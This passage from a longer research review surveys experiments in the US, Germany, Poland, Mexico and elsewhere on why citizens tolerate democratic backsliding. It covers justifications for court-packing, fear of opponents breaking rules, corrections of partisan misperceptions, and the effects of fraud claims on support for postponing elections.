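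This account differs from Krishnarajan's because a majoritarian does not need to like the policy. In principle, she should accept a packed court from either party, as long as that party won the election. An appeal to the government's mandate should therefore work well on her. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) cites experiments by Titelman and colleagues in which British and Spanish participants endorsed stronger executives or less independent courts when the reforms came with such an argument.

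Evidence from Germany and Poland gives this idea much less support. Kaftan and Gessler, in *The Democracy I Like*, asked 638 Germans and 651 Poles to imagine a government that they had voted for and whose policies they supported. The government then announced that it would ban demonstrations against its plans, limit the courts' power to overturn unconstitutional decisions, or push through reforms that most people did not want. Each participant saw one of these three announcements, with a justification and a critic's objection. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to demonstrate against the plan, defend it among acquaintances and vote for the government again.

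Participants punished the government least for ignoring the majority and more for limiting the courts or banning demonstrations. This is roughly the opposite of how majoritarians should respond, since they should object most to ignoring the majority and care little about the courts. The differences were modest, and the largest, in willingness to vote for the government again, was 0.47 points.

Kaftan and Gessler also looked for majoritarians directly, by asking how important various institutions were for democracy. They expected some people to value majority rule but not the courts, and others to do the reverse, but very few fitted either description. Factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer alike, showed that participants who wanted weaker courts also tended to favour letting the government ban demonstrations and carry out reforms without majority support, a pattern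 that reflects a preference for strong government and has little to do with the will of the people.

The two sets of findings may conflict less than they appear to. Most Germans and Poles in the study said it was important both for the people to have the last say and for the courts to be able to stop the government. Someone who holds both beliefs isn't a majoritarian, but she can use the first to justify an attack on a court by a government she likes. An appeal to the majority could work by reminding her of that belief. Americans may also think about democracy differently from Germans and Poles.

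In Germany and Poland, how much people valued the institution under attack predicted whether they resisted. Those who had rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 were by far the most likely to punish the government, while those who had rated it 5 behaved much like those who had rated it lower. Only 65 percent gave the right to demonstrate a 6 or 7. A government might therefore gain by persuading people that a court or a broadcaster matters little to democracy, though Kaftan and Gessler measured these beliefs without trying to change them.

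### Small steps towards a power grab

Citizens may also miss an undemocratic act because little has happened yet. Clayton distinguishes "groundwork" actions, which make a later power grab possible, from the power grab itself. In Ecuador, for example, the president sued a major newspaper for defamation. Few people saw the lawsuit as a grave threat at the time, but it helped create a country without free and independent media.

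Clayton ran survey experiments with large samples of Americans, using descriptions of real proposals to change election rules. Participants saw groundwork actions, which would enable later power grabs, as much less threatening than the power grabs themselves, and supported them considerably more. When politicians justified a groundwork action as good for democracy, participants saw it as less threatening and supported it more. Support was higher still when the participant's own party was responsible, with comfortable majorities of both Democrats and Republicans backing the action whether or not it was justified to them. Republicans were less alarmed than Democrats to begin with, but supporters of both parties judged their own party more leniently.

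People are right to worry less about a groundwork action than about a power grab. A law that lets politicians replace election officials may never lead to a stolen election, and some such laws have honest purposes. The danger is that people judge each step separately. Suppose an incumbent who is set to lose an election by 8 percentage points passes five measures that each improve his margin by 2 points. If voters rebel only against measures worth more than 3 points, they tolerate all five, and the incumbent wins by 2. Clayton cites a similar but bleaker mathematical model by Luo and Przeworski, in which citizens recognise the incumbent as an autocrat only when they can no longer remove him.

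Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, whom she also cites, argue that citizens who care about democracy may back a reform because they don't know its purpose, and regret their support once the government's intentions become clear. They combined a formal model with a survey experiment in Poland. The government there said its judicial reforms would remove the lingering influence of people from the communist era, which could seem plausible to anyone who remembered that era.

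There are therefore many plausible ways to justify a groundwork action. Clayton's results suggest that such justifications work, at least when they come from a person's own party.

### Justifications in a realistic news story

Leaders who attack democracy often say they are defending it. Bor and Mazepus give the example of Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's president, who said he was protecting freedom, democracy and the constitutional order when he declared martial law in 2024. They wanted to know whether such claims persuade anyone once critics have responded.

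Their American experiment ran from 1 to 5 November 2024, just before the presidential election, with 3,008 participants. Participants read a short news article about a new state law. The law let the secretary of state, who runs a state's elections, appoint special commissioners in any county where irregularities were suspected. It also let the secretary order new elections if they found any evidence of wrongdoing. The law was thus a groundwork action that could make it much easier to reverse election results.

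Versions of the article differed in whether Democrats or Republicans had passed the law and in how the party's spokesperson responded. The spokesperson either declined to comment, said the party's firm majority gave it a mandate, or said the law would stop the other party from committing election fraud. The last justification is an argument from threat, which works through people's beliefs about their opponents. In every version, an opposition senator attacked the law, and a non-partisan organisation warned that the governor could use it to "usurp control over election results".

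Participants then said how strongly they supported or opposed the law, and Bor and Mazepus converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Support was 0.10 higher (about 0.3 SD) when the participant's own party had passed the law. The appeal to the majority raised support by 0.004 and the appeal to the threat raised it by 0.01, but neither increase was measurably different from zero. The sample was large enough to rule out, with high confidence, an effect of either appeal larger than 0.12 SD.

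Many participants hardly noticed the justifications, so the lack of an effect doesn't mean that people saw through them. When Bor and Mazepus asked afterwards what reason the spokesperson had given, 59 percent picked the right answer from three options. Only 56 percent correctly named the party. Random guessing among three options is right a third of the time, so if everyone who had forgotten the justification guessed, fewer than 40 percent of participants remembered it.

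Justifications did make a small difference among the attentive participants. The appeal to the majority raised their support by 0.05 and the appeal to the threat by 0.06, while sharing a party with the lawmakers raised it by 0.27. Bor and Mazepus advise caution about these figures because participants who remembered one version may differ from those who remembered another.

The wording of the final question may also have hidden part of the effect. It described the law to everybody as one "passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people whose spokesperson had declined to comment were given a respectable reason for it. The experiment shows that democratic rhetoric added almost nothing to that reason, but not how people would have judged the law if they had been given no reason for it.

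Despite the criticism in the article, participants reacted mildly. On average they placed themselves near the middle of the scale, slightly above it when their own party had passed the law and slightly below it when the other party had.

Bor and Mazepus tried to measure the largest effect a justification could have. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they surveyed 2,000 people in Poland about a plan to give the governing party more control over public media by changing the law on the National Broadcasting Council. The issue was familiar because the Law and Justice party had taken over public television in this way after winning the 2015 election. The party in the story was either the participant's most liked or least liked party.

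This time participants had to answer questions about the party and the justification before giving their opinion. Anyone who made a mistake had to reread the article. Only 43 percent got both answers right on the first attempt, even though 98 percent had passed a general attention check just before. After the second reading, the figure rose to 73 percent.

| Effect on support (0–1 scale) | United States | Poland |
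|---|---|---|
| Own party responsible | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Appeal to the majority | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Appeal to the other party's threat | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Of the four justification effects in the table, only the effect of appealing to the threat in Poland (0.13 SD) was distinguishable from chance. The party effect was twice as large in Poland as in America, but Bor and Mazepus point out that in Poland they compared people's favourite party with their least favourite, a wider gap than many Americans feel between Democrats and Republicans.

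The Polish averages combine different results for the two parties. Justifications from the party a respondent disliked had no effect. When they came from the respondent's favourite party, the appeal to the majority raised support by 0.06 and the appeal to the threat by 0.08, or roughly 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. Those are still small changes, and Bor and Mazepus had not planned this comparison as a main test. But an incumbent has most to fear from losing its own supporters, so a justification that persuades only them may be enough.

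*Justifying the Unjustifiable*, a study from the Czech Republic, asked these supporters to judge several undemocratic proposals by their own party, with different arguments in favour. Appeals to stability made people respond less harshly, and appeals to majority rule did so to a lesser extent. Arguments about political polarisation or the economy had no detectable effect. None of the justifications changed how likely people were to vote for the party.

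That last result probably reflects how people vote as much as how justifications work. If most supporters would have voted for their party anyway, as they did in Jacob's Polish experiment, a justification can win back few votes. Softer judgements could still matter where an incumbent fears protest more than losing an election, but the Czech results don't show that people who judged a proposal less harshly would also have stayed home rather than protest.

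### Adding judges

When Franklin D. Roosevelt proposed enlarging the US Supreme Court in 1937, he said he wanted to make justice faster and cheaper. Court-packing is easy to explain this way because courts do have backlogs and new judges can reduce them.

The political scientists Amanda Driscoll and Michael Nelson tested how much the explanation for court packing reduces opposition to it (*These two arguments make Americans less opposed to court packing*, Good Authority, 2019). In autumn 2018 they told a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about a senator's bill to add 64 federal appeals judges (a 37 percent increase) and 189 trial judges (nearly 30 percent). Some participants read that legal experts saw the bill as a way to manage a growing caseload. Others read that the experts saw it as an attempt to fill the courts with like-minded judges.

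Both versions added the same number of judges, but 33 percent approved of the administrative plan and only 14 percent approved of the political one. The explanation also affected voting intentions, as 36 percent said they would vote for the senator in the administrative version and 17 percent in the political version.

According to Driscoll and Nelson, belonging to the sponsor's party mattered even more. Overall, 23 percent of people supported the bill, but 40 percent did when the senator sponsoring it belonged to their party. Both the bill and its sponsor got more support from people in the sponsor's party, whichever explanation they had read.

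These effects are large compared with those in Bor and Mazepus's experiments, but some people who approved of the administrative plan weren't tolerating anything undemocratic. Participants who heard from experts that the plan was meant to clear a backlog had good reason to think it was an ordinary reform rather than court-packing.

People can also learn far more from an expert's assessment than from a politician's own explanation. Suppose 20 out of every 100 plans to add judges are attempts to capture the courts, and the other 80 are honest. All 100 governments mention the backlog, so a citizen who hears this explanation should still put the chance of a capture at 20 percent. Now suppose experts call a plan political in 16 of the 20 captures and, by mistake, in 8 of the 80 honest cases. If they call a plan political, the chance of a capture rises to 16 in 24, or 67 percent. If they call it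 administrative, the chance falls to 4 in 76, or about 5 percent.

People are less strict with politicians than they should be under this calculation. The two researchers also ran online versions of the experiment that included a plan with no stated reason. Compared with that plan, support was higher when the plan had the administrative explanation and lower when it had the political one. The pattern was the same in a 2019 version in which the senator, rather than the experts, gave the reason. A self-serving explanation can therefore help when nobody in the story disputes it.

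Incumbents can also weaken a court without adding judges, for instance by taking away its power to decide certain cases. Researchers call all such measures court-curbing. In a mid-2019 experiment reported in *Are courts “different?”*, Driscoll and Nelson (2023) told 1,586 Americans about a senator's proposal. Some read that the senator wanted to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases about provision for LGBT students in public schools. Others read that the senator wanted to take the same issue away from the Department of Education, or to name a post office after Benjamin Franklin. The researchers combined participants' views of the senator and the proposal, their willingness to campaign and their vote into a score from 0 to 1.

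The senator with the post office averaged 0.52. Attacking the department lowered that by 0.07 points, and attacking the Supreme Court lowered it by another 0.06. This suggests that Americans protect courts more than other institutions, but the extra penalty came mainly from people in the other party. It was 0.10 among them and 0.03 among the senator's own party, which is too small to tell apart from zero. When Driscoll and Nelson looked only at votes, they found no extra penalty for attacking the court, even among the other party's supporters.

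Driscoll and Nelson's *The Costs of Court Curbing* found that voters punish attacks on the Supreme Court, but that most of the punishment comes from the third of Americans who respect the Court most. The penalty, measured against a senator with a harmless proposal, was five times as large in that group as among everyone else. The other two-thirds did not punish an attacker when the alternative was a senator who defended the Court.

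In this study, the penalty was similar whether or not the senator belonged to the participant's party. This fits Frederiksen's finding that party loyalty adds support but doesn't remove the penalty for undemocratic conduct. However, once participants knew the candidates' parties and positions on other issues, this information affected their votes more than the attack on the Court did.

### Why the experiments disagree

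In Driscoll and Nelson's stories, nobody disputed the justification. In every version of Bor and Mazepus's, an opposition politician and an independent organisation attacked the law, which may well account for much of the difference in results. Bor and Mazepus cite Robison, who found that politicians' explanations of ordinary policies fail when other speakers suggest an ulterior motive, and Hobolt and Osnabrügge, who found that criticism can lower people's opinion of politicians who break democratic norms. A justification seems to work best when it is the only account people hear. If so, the same justification should work better for an incumbent who controls the main broadcasters or acts before the opposition has worked out its response.

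Criticism can't be the whole explanation. Kaftan and Gessler's participants also read criticism in every story, yet those who placed little value on the institution under attack remained tolerant. In Bor and Mazepus's experiments, people supported their own party's law more than the other party's, even when the party gave no reason for it and the article included only criticism of the law.

Attention also differed between the studies, since a one-sentence explanation in a short description is easier to notice and remember than a quotation in the middle of a news article. Bor and Mazepus's Polish results show that making people read more carefully brings out a small effect that skimming may hide. But most people skim political news, so the American null result is probably the better guide to the effect of one quotation in one article. It is a weaker guide to the effect of hearing the same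 justification every day for months, which none of these experiments tested on supporters.

The choice of act matters too, though it's hard to say how much. Court-packing can be presented as an ordinary fix for a shortage of judges, whereas a law that lets a party official order new elections looks suspicious even to people who know little about politics. Yet a good justification doesn't always help, even for court-packing. Albertus and Grossman (2021) found that people in the United States, Argentina, Mexico and Brazil were more willing to accept it from their own party, but changing the justification didn't make them more willing.

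None of these experiments included an incumbent who postponed an election or threw out a completed count. Bor and Mazepus came closest, with a law that would permit new elections. Incumbents who do either usually claim there is a serious problem, such as a disaster or fraud. People who believe that factual claim may conclude that holding the election on time or accepting the count would be the undemocratic choice.

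## Beliefs that opponents would break the rules or that democracy is already broken

Marta, the nurse in the earlier examples, objected when her government postponed regional elections. She might accept the delay if she thought the opposition planned to abolish those elections as soon as it took office. She might also accept it if she thought officials had been rigging them for years, because then she would lose nothing by the delay. In both cases, she would value democracy as much as before and wouldn't like the government any more than she did.

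### The subversion dilemma

In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023), Braley, Lenz and colleagues explain how fear of opponents can lead people who value democracy to damage it. A voter who wants fair elections comes to believe the other party is about to rig them. If her party keeps to the rules, it could lose power and never get a fair chance to win it back. She decides her side should break the rules first, or at least she doesn't punish her leaders for doing so. The other party's supporters then see her side breaking the rules, which confirms their fears, and they reason the same way.

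Braley and her co-authors call this a "subversion dilemma", after the security dilemma in international relations, in which fear of an attack leads a country to strike first. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for such a voter.

| | Opponents keep the rules | Opponents break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Her party keeps the rules | 4 | 0 |
| Her party breaks the rules | 3 | 2 |

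She likes it best when everybody keeps the rules. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her opponents will break them. Keeping the rules is then worth 3.2 points to her on average (80 percent of 4), and breaking them is worth 2.8. If she thinks the chance is 70 percent, keeping the rules is worth 1.2 points and breaking them is worth 2.3. She starts to prefer breaking the rules when the chance passes one in three, although her scores for the four outcomes stay the same.

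Braley and her co-authors also compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in the standard version of that game, breaking the rules makes sense whatever the other side does. In this example it makes sense only if the voter is frightened enough, so better information about her opponents could change her mind.

Many Americans already fear that the other party would break democratic rules. Dizikes, in *Facing up to democratic distrust*, describes a survey that asked 1,973 people about seven undemocratic actions, such as banning rallies or limiting polling stations. Democrats thought Republicans would be willing to take 5.0 of the seven, but Republicans said they would take only 1.2. Republicans put the figure for Democrats at 5.2, while Democrats put their own at 1.5. If voters treated these shares as probabilities, the average partisan would see a more than 70 percent chance that an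 opponent would be willing to take a given action, while self-reports imply about 20 percent.

Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, found a similar mistake when they asked about values instead of actions. In their second study, Democrats estimated that the average Democrat valued features of democracy such as fair elections 77 percent more than the average Republican did. Republicans estimated a gap of 88 percent in their own party's favor.

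The "true" figures are based on what people say about themselves, which may be too flattering. Graham and Svolik's participants condemned undemocratic practices in a questionnaire but then mostly stayed with candidates who favoured those practices. The survey behind the "true" figures also asked about ordinary members of the other party, whereas voters may be more afraid of its leaders. According to *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of American public opinion, people in both parties overwhelmingly reject violations of democratic norms, even though some of their politicians have committed them. A voter who learns that the other party's supporters respect the rules could therefore still have good reason to worry about its politicians.

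### Correcting the mistake

People who thought their opponents were more willing to break the rules were also more willing to do so themselves, even after the researchers controlled for party loyalty, policy views and dislike of the other party. But people who would break the rules may assume that everyone else would too, so the researchers had to change what people believed about their opponents to find out whether the belief itself has an effect.

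Dizikes reports that in an experiment with 2,545 Americans, researchers asked participants seven questions about the other party's commitment to democracy and told some of them, after each answer, what members of that party had actually said. Participants who received this feedback rated their opponents' willingness to break the rules at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among those who didn't. The feedback also made people less willing to break the rules themselves and less likely to choose hypothetical candidates who would.

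Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A second experiment used a format that made the later questions harder to anticipate, and the results were broadly similar.

The effect also appeared in Germany, where several parties compete and it is less obvious who the opponents are. *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) found that the correction reduced people's own willingness to break the rules from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fall of 0.4 SD and slightly more than in the original study. Politicians respond to corrections too. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 534 state legislators.

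In ordinary politics, someone usually has a reason to dispute good news about an opponent. Druckman's *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (2023) tested how correcting people's misperceptions of the other party affects them when they also read competing information. His working paper, *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (2022), gives the average scores of the 1,384 Americans who took part.

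| What participants read | Support for undemocratic acts (0–100) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.9 |
| Correction | 18.0 |
| Correction, plus a note that polls can be unreliable | 26.1 |
| Correction, plus a study that made opponents look undemocratic | 24.4 |

The correction reduced support by almost 10 points. A short paragraph about the poor record of election polls in 2020 removed about four-fifths of that effect, although it contained no evidence that opponents were undemocratic. In Graham and Svolik's study (last row), reading that more than 95 percent of the other party would vote for a candidate with undemocratic positions removed about two-thirds of the effect. To keep supporters afraid, an incumbent may therefore only have to cast doubt on reassuring evidence.

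Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are even more sceptical. They followed 9,810 people over time and found that many people's views of the other party fluctuated so much that an ordinary month's change would probably outweigh the effect of any correction. They argue that beliefs held this weakly are unlikely to cause much hostility. They also reviewed 67 statistical tests from earlier work and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, changing beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on support for undemocratic practices.

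Some participants in those experiments saw false statistics that made their opponents look worse than they had thought. They believed the statistics but became no more hostile and no more supportive of undemocratic practices. Showing people such statistics is closer to what an incumbent's campaign would do than any correction is.

Perhaps most people already expected the other side to break the rules. In the scoring example, a voter who puts the chance of cheating at 70 percent already wants her party to break the rules, so raising her estimate to 90 percent would not change her preference. A campaign would have more to gain from people who still trust the other side, but they may be hard to convince. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives* describes a Canadian experiment in which researchers reminded participants of a party's undemocratic behaviour during the 2022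 truckers' protest. Participants thought worse of an opposing party only if they already had strong opinions about the protest, and that result came from an unplanned analysis. Reminders about their own party didn't change their view of it.

### When the other side did it first

An incumbent can also point to something the other party has already done. In 2004, Venezuela's legislature, which supported President Hugo Chávez, expanded the Supreme Court from 20 seats to 32. Chávez's supporters said this was necessary because the court favoured the opposition. In the United States, Republican senators refused to consider any nominee for a Supreme Court seat that fell vacant in Barack Obama's last year as president, and his Republican successor filled it. Some Democrats call that seat stolen and want to enlarge the Court in response.

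Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, suggest that people might accept such replies to punish the other side, cancel out its unfair advantage, or deter it from doing the same again. None of these motives requires party loyalty, since most people think it fair to answer bad behaviour in kind.

In a July 2023 experiment, 1,500 Americans judged several power plays described without naming any party. In each case, half the participants were also told that the other side had broken the rules first. The table shows how many called each act "somewhat" or "very" justified or democratic.

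| Act | Justified: act alone | Justified: as a reply | Democratic: act alone | Democratic: as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing districts to win seats | 24% | 37% | 29% | 36% |
| Enlarging courts to appoint allies | 31% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Ignoring court rulings | 24% | 32% | 31% | 34% |

The researchers also asked about a governor who banned rallies by groups on the opposite political wing. An earlier ban by the other side raised the share who thought the governor's ban was justified by 4 to 4.5 percentage points. In every case, opinions on whether the act was justified changed more than opinions on whether it was democratic, or about as much. Many people seem to have accepted the act as fair while still thinking it broke a rule, although some came to think it didn't break one. Lupu and colleagues suggest that people with only vague ideas of what democracy requires may see both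 parties doing something and conclude that it must be normal.

When independents learned that the other party had packed the courts first, the share who called court-packing justified rose by 13 points, as did the share who called it democratic. Democrats and Republicans barely changed their views. Independents had been stricter to begin with, and the explanation brought them roughly level with the partisans. This matters because earlier experiments left some hope that voters without strong party loyalty would punish an incumbent whose own supporters wouldn't.

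The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people each in Colombia and Peru, where only 13 and 9 percent of people identify with a party. The effects were weaker among people without a party. Colombians found court-packing more justified and more democratic when it was a response to earlier court-packing, but the change in Peru was too small to distinguish from chance. When a president ignored court rulings after an earlier case of the same, Colombians found this more justified and Peruvians found it more democratic. An earlier ban on rallies made no clear difference in either country. Retaliation may be a more familiar argument in the United States, where the same two parties face each other at every election.

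A separate survey in 15 Latin American countries asked whether politicians could justifiably act "at the margin of the law" if the other side did. Agreement ranged from 28 percent in Colombia to 60 percent in El Salvador. About as many people would accept this from politicians trying to keep their promises.

These results look stronger than those in Bor and Mazepus's study, where a spokesperson only warned of a threat and faced critics in the same article. Lupu and his co-authors mostly presented the other side's offence as an undisputed fact. The exception was the governor who ignored court rulings. Participants had only his word that the other party had packed the courts, but the share who thought he was justified still rose by 8 points. Even with a provocation, most Americans rejected all three acts in the table.

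### When democracy already looks broken

A leader who can't accuse an opponent of wrongdoing can't justify undemocratic acts as retaliation, but he might still persuade people that their country's democracy is worthless, so that they have little to lose if he damages it. *Building Tolerance for Backsliding by Trash-Talking Democracy* (2025) argues that leaders can build tolerance for such damage by disparaging their own democracies to their citizens.

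The argument fits the scoring model from earlier in the report. Ana took 12 points off the incumbent for packing the constitutional court, leaving the incumbent at −13 and the challenger at −9. If the incumbent persuaded her that the court was already corrupt, she might take off only 6 points. The incumbent would then score −7 and keep her vote. Ana would still value independent courts and think no worse of the challenger, but she would believe this court had already lost its independence.

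Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024, repeatedly attacked the agency that runs the country's national elections. *Restoring institutional confidence in backsliding democracies* used text analysis to show how harsh these attacks were and survey experiments to test their effect. Reading the attacks could lower people's confidence in the agency, but confidence recovered, even among the president's supporters, when people also read a rebuttal from an organisation that Mexicans regard as nonpartisan.

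That result is unusual because most of the experiments found loyal supporters hard to sway. The source probably matters, since a president's supporters have an obvious reason to ignore the opposition but less reason to ignore a neutral body. Druckman found that competing information cancelled the effect of reassurance about opponents, and in Mexico it cancelled the effect of an attack on an institution. Both messages worked much better without competing information, and politicians' justifications seem to as well.

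The Mexican experiments measured confidence in the election agency, and a person can distrust an agency without wanting the president to take it over. Kaftan and Gessler found that people who thought an institution mattered less to democracy were less likely to punish an attack on it. That makes it plausible that the president's attacks also raised tolerance for undemocratic acts, but this inference combines two separate studies from different countries. Someone can also think this agency does its job badly and still believe that election agencies matter.

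People may lose faith in democracy for good reasons too. For *Apex Corruption Erodes Democratic Values*, Rivera, Seira and Jha (2026) recruited more than 3,300 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca shortly before the 2021 congressional elections. Some watched three minutes of real footage of senior politicians exchanging stacks of cash. The politicians came either from the ruling party, Morena, which had promised to end corruption, or from the opposition.

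In a study by Rivera and colleagues, people who saw footage of corruption became less supportive of democracy (by 0.16 SD) and less trusting of democratic institutions (by 0.19 SD). Their turnout, measured from official records, fell by 4 to 6.2 percentage points on average, and by 15.6 points if they had seen the footage a week before the vote. They were also 43 percent less willing to volunteer as election observers. Turnout rose by 8 to 10 points among another group, who watched a video about Mexico's poor economic record. Rivera and colleagues think people treat a weak economy as a problem that voting can solve, whereas corruption at the top makes them doubt the system.

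They found a smaller effect of the same kind outside the experiment. Across 17 Latin American countries, people who answered a survey just after a major corruption scandal broke supported democracy 0.07 standard deviations less than people who answered just before. Scandals involving lower officials made little or no difference.

These findings support the idea that bad news about leaders can damage people's faith in democracy, but an incumbent would have trouble using them. The effects were strongest when the footage showed the ruling party, which no government wants to broadcast. Footage of the opposition would be more useful to an incumbent but seems to do less damage. General support for democracy also predicts behaviour poorly, as earlier sections showed, so a fall of 0.16 SD doesn't necessarily mean that people would let the government cancel an election. The fall in turnout is more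 worrying, because people who don't vote can't punish an incumbent at the polls for undemocratic acts.

### Dislike and fear in the megastudy

Many attempts to protect American democracy assume that people accept undemocratic acts because they hate the other party. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited researchers and campaigners to submit short treatments, chose 25 of the 252 they received, and tried them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Everybody answered the same questions, so the treatments can be compared directly.

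Of the 25 interventions, 23 made people less hostile to the other party, the most effective by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. Four increased that support, including three that had made people less hostile.

In one of those four, participants were told that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" who are tired of political conflict. That message reduced hostility by 10.2 points, almost as much as the most effective treatment. In another, participants were asked to describe someone from the other party whom they liked. In a third, they were assured that their own party would dominate politics for the foreseeable future. This made them slightly more tolerant of undemocratic acts, though it should have made them less tolerant if fear of losing elections were the cause.

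The most effective treatment was Braley and colleagues' correction, which told people how few of their opponents supported undemocratic actions. It reduced support for such actions by 5.8 points, from an average of 26.5 without treatment. The second most effective was a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed or weakened, such as Venezuela and Turkey. The video, which ended with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, reduced support by 4.7 points. An advertisement in which both candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the 2020 result reduced it by 2.2 points.

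The collapse video worked better than Frederiksen's written warning that democracy was in danger, which hardly affected how participants judged undemocratic candidates. Pictures of police repression may frighten people more than text does, and the video's viewers also answered questions about how they could protect democracy. A warning that democracy could collapse also implies that it is still worth saving, which contradicts a leader's claim that it is worthless. But the video slightly increased support for political violence, mainly among the most conservative Republicans, many of whom may have seen the Capitol attack as a legitimate protest.

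Across the 25 treatments, effects on hostility were only weakly correlated with effects on support for undemocratic practices (0.25). Researchers and campaigners had forecast a correlation about twice as strong.

Hostility still affects votes, since treatments that reduced it also tended to make people less willing to vote for their own party's undemocratic candidates. The scoring model can explain the difference. If Boris comes to dislike the challenger less, he has less to lose by abandoning an incumbent who packs a court, even if his opinion of court-packing hasn't changed.

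### How large the effects are and how long they last

The table compares the main results in standard deviations (SDs). For the American studies, each figure is the change in points divided by the untreated group's SD.

| Treatment | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correction alone, Druckman | Support for undemocratic acts | −0.44 SD |
| Correction plus doubt about polls, Druckman | Support for undemocratic acts | −0.08 SD |
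| Correction, Freitag and colleagues | Own willingness to break rules | −0.4 SD |
| Correction, Voelkel and colleagues | Support for undemocratic practices | −0.25 SD |
| Collapse video, Voelkel and colleagues | Support for undemocratic practices | −0.20 SD |
| Corruption footage, Rivera and colleagues | Support for democracy | −0.16 SD |

The first figure may be so large partly because Druckman's participants had just received a similar correction about political violence. The effects of the other corrections are still large for a few minutes of reading, and they compare well with those of the justifications in Bor and Mazepus's experiments, where the largest average effect was 0.13 SD. But all the corrections made people less tolerant, and the evidence that an incumbent could make people more tolerant is weaker. Retaliation increased acceptance by up to 13 percentage points among Americans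 as a whole, while false statistics about opponents had no effect.

Voelkel and colleagues contacted 8,644 of their participants again about two weeks later. Among treatments that had worked at first, 32 percent of the effect on hostility remained, compared with 42 percent of the effect on support for undemocratic candidates and only 7 percent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices. If the best treatment's 5.8-point effect on support for undemocratic practices had faded at that rate, it would have shrunk to 0.4 points.

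The corruption footage had a much more lasting effect. Support for democracy stayed lower for at least four months, and a second scandal seemed to reduce it further. Real footage of a politician taking cash is hard to explain away, whereas a table of survey results is easy to forget and later political news may contradict it. Citizens may also keep remembering a scandal because they continue to see the politicians involved.

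How long a persuasive effect must last to help an incumbent depends on the act. An incumbent who postpones an election mainly has to avoid protests in the following days and weeks, so even a brief rise in tolerance could help. After packing a court, an incumbent may not face voters for years, so a message whose effect fades within two weeks would have to be repeated or replaced before the election.

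## Fraud claims and support for postponing or reversing elections

In June 2017, Malka and Lelkes surveyed 1,325 Americans about postponing the 2020 presidential election, and reported the answers of the 650 who identified with or leaned towards the Republican Party. Fifty-two percent of these Republicans said they would support a delay if President Donald Trump wanted to postpone the election "until the country can make sure that only eligible American citizens can vote". Support rose to 56 percent if Republicans in Congress also wanted the delay.

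Graham and Svolik's candidates proposed nothing as drastic as postponing an election, yet about half of a president's supporters seemed ready to let him do it. But the order of the survey questions made it easy to say yes, because people who have just said that fraud is common will find it awkward to oppose a remedy for it. Before the question about postponement, participants answered whether Trump won the popular vote in 2016, whether millions of illegal immigrants had voted, and how often voter fraud occurs. Among Republicans, 68 percent believed that millions of illegal immigrants had voted, and 73 percent thought fraud happened somewhat or very often.

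The question's wording probably raised support too. It named Trump, which gave Republicans a party cue (a signal of where their own side stands). It also gave the delay a purpose that few people would object to, but didn't say how long the delay would last or who would decide when the problem was fixed. Malka and Lelkes didn't test other versions of the question, so their poll can't show how many points each feature added.

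*In new poll, half of Republicans say they would support postponing election*, published by The Day, is cautious about its result. It expects that a real proposal would meet a torrent of opposition, probably including some prominent Republicans. It also suggests that a bitter public fight might push more Republicans towards the president.

People who believed the fraud claims were more likely to support postponement, as were strong Republicans, younger and less educated people, and those who knew less about politics. Loyalty to Trump could explain both the belief and the support, in which case spreading the fraud claims further would not increase support for postponement.

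By 2020 Trump had raised the idea of a delay himself. *To vote or not to vote?* (Craig and Gainous, 2024) reports a survey experiment, run before the 2020 election, that tested whether fraud claims increased support for a delay. It used two messages, one claiming that voter fraud is common and the other that it is rare and that more postal voting would hardly increase it. People who received the false message that fraud is common were more likely to support a hypothetical proposal to postpone the presidential election. The size of the effect depended on their party and how much they knew about politics.

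This is the most direct evidence that a fraud message can raise tolerance for postponing an election, but it comes from an unusual year. Dozens of countries had just postponed elections because of COVID-19, and Americans already worried about crowded polling stations may have needed little persuasion. The same message might have less effect when people have no other reason to want a delay.

### What fraud claims do to trust in elections

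Most experiments on fraud claims have measured trust in elections, which is only indirectly related to tolerance of undemocratic acts. After the 2018 midterm elections, several leading Republicans alleged fraud without evidence while officials were still counting votes. A few weeks later, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues surveyed 4,283 Americans for *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021). One group read four of these politicians' real tweets alleging fraud, and another read eight. A third group read the four tweets followed by four fact-checks from news organisations, and a fourth read tweets unrelated to politics.

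Four tweets reduced confidence in elections by 0.15 SD compared with the non-political tweets, and eight reduced it by 0.17 SD. Eight tweets had a stronger effect on the politicians' own side, reducing confidence by 0.27 SD among Republicans and 0.34 SD among people who approved of Trump. These effects are sizeable for a minute or two of reading. They were also specific to what the tweets alleged. Participants' belief that ballots were safe from tampering, which none of the tweets had questioned, didn't change.

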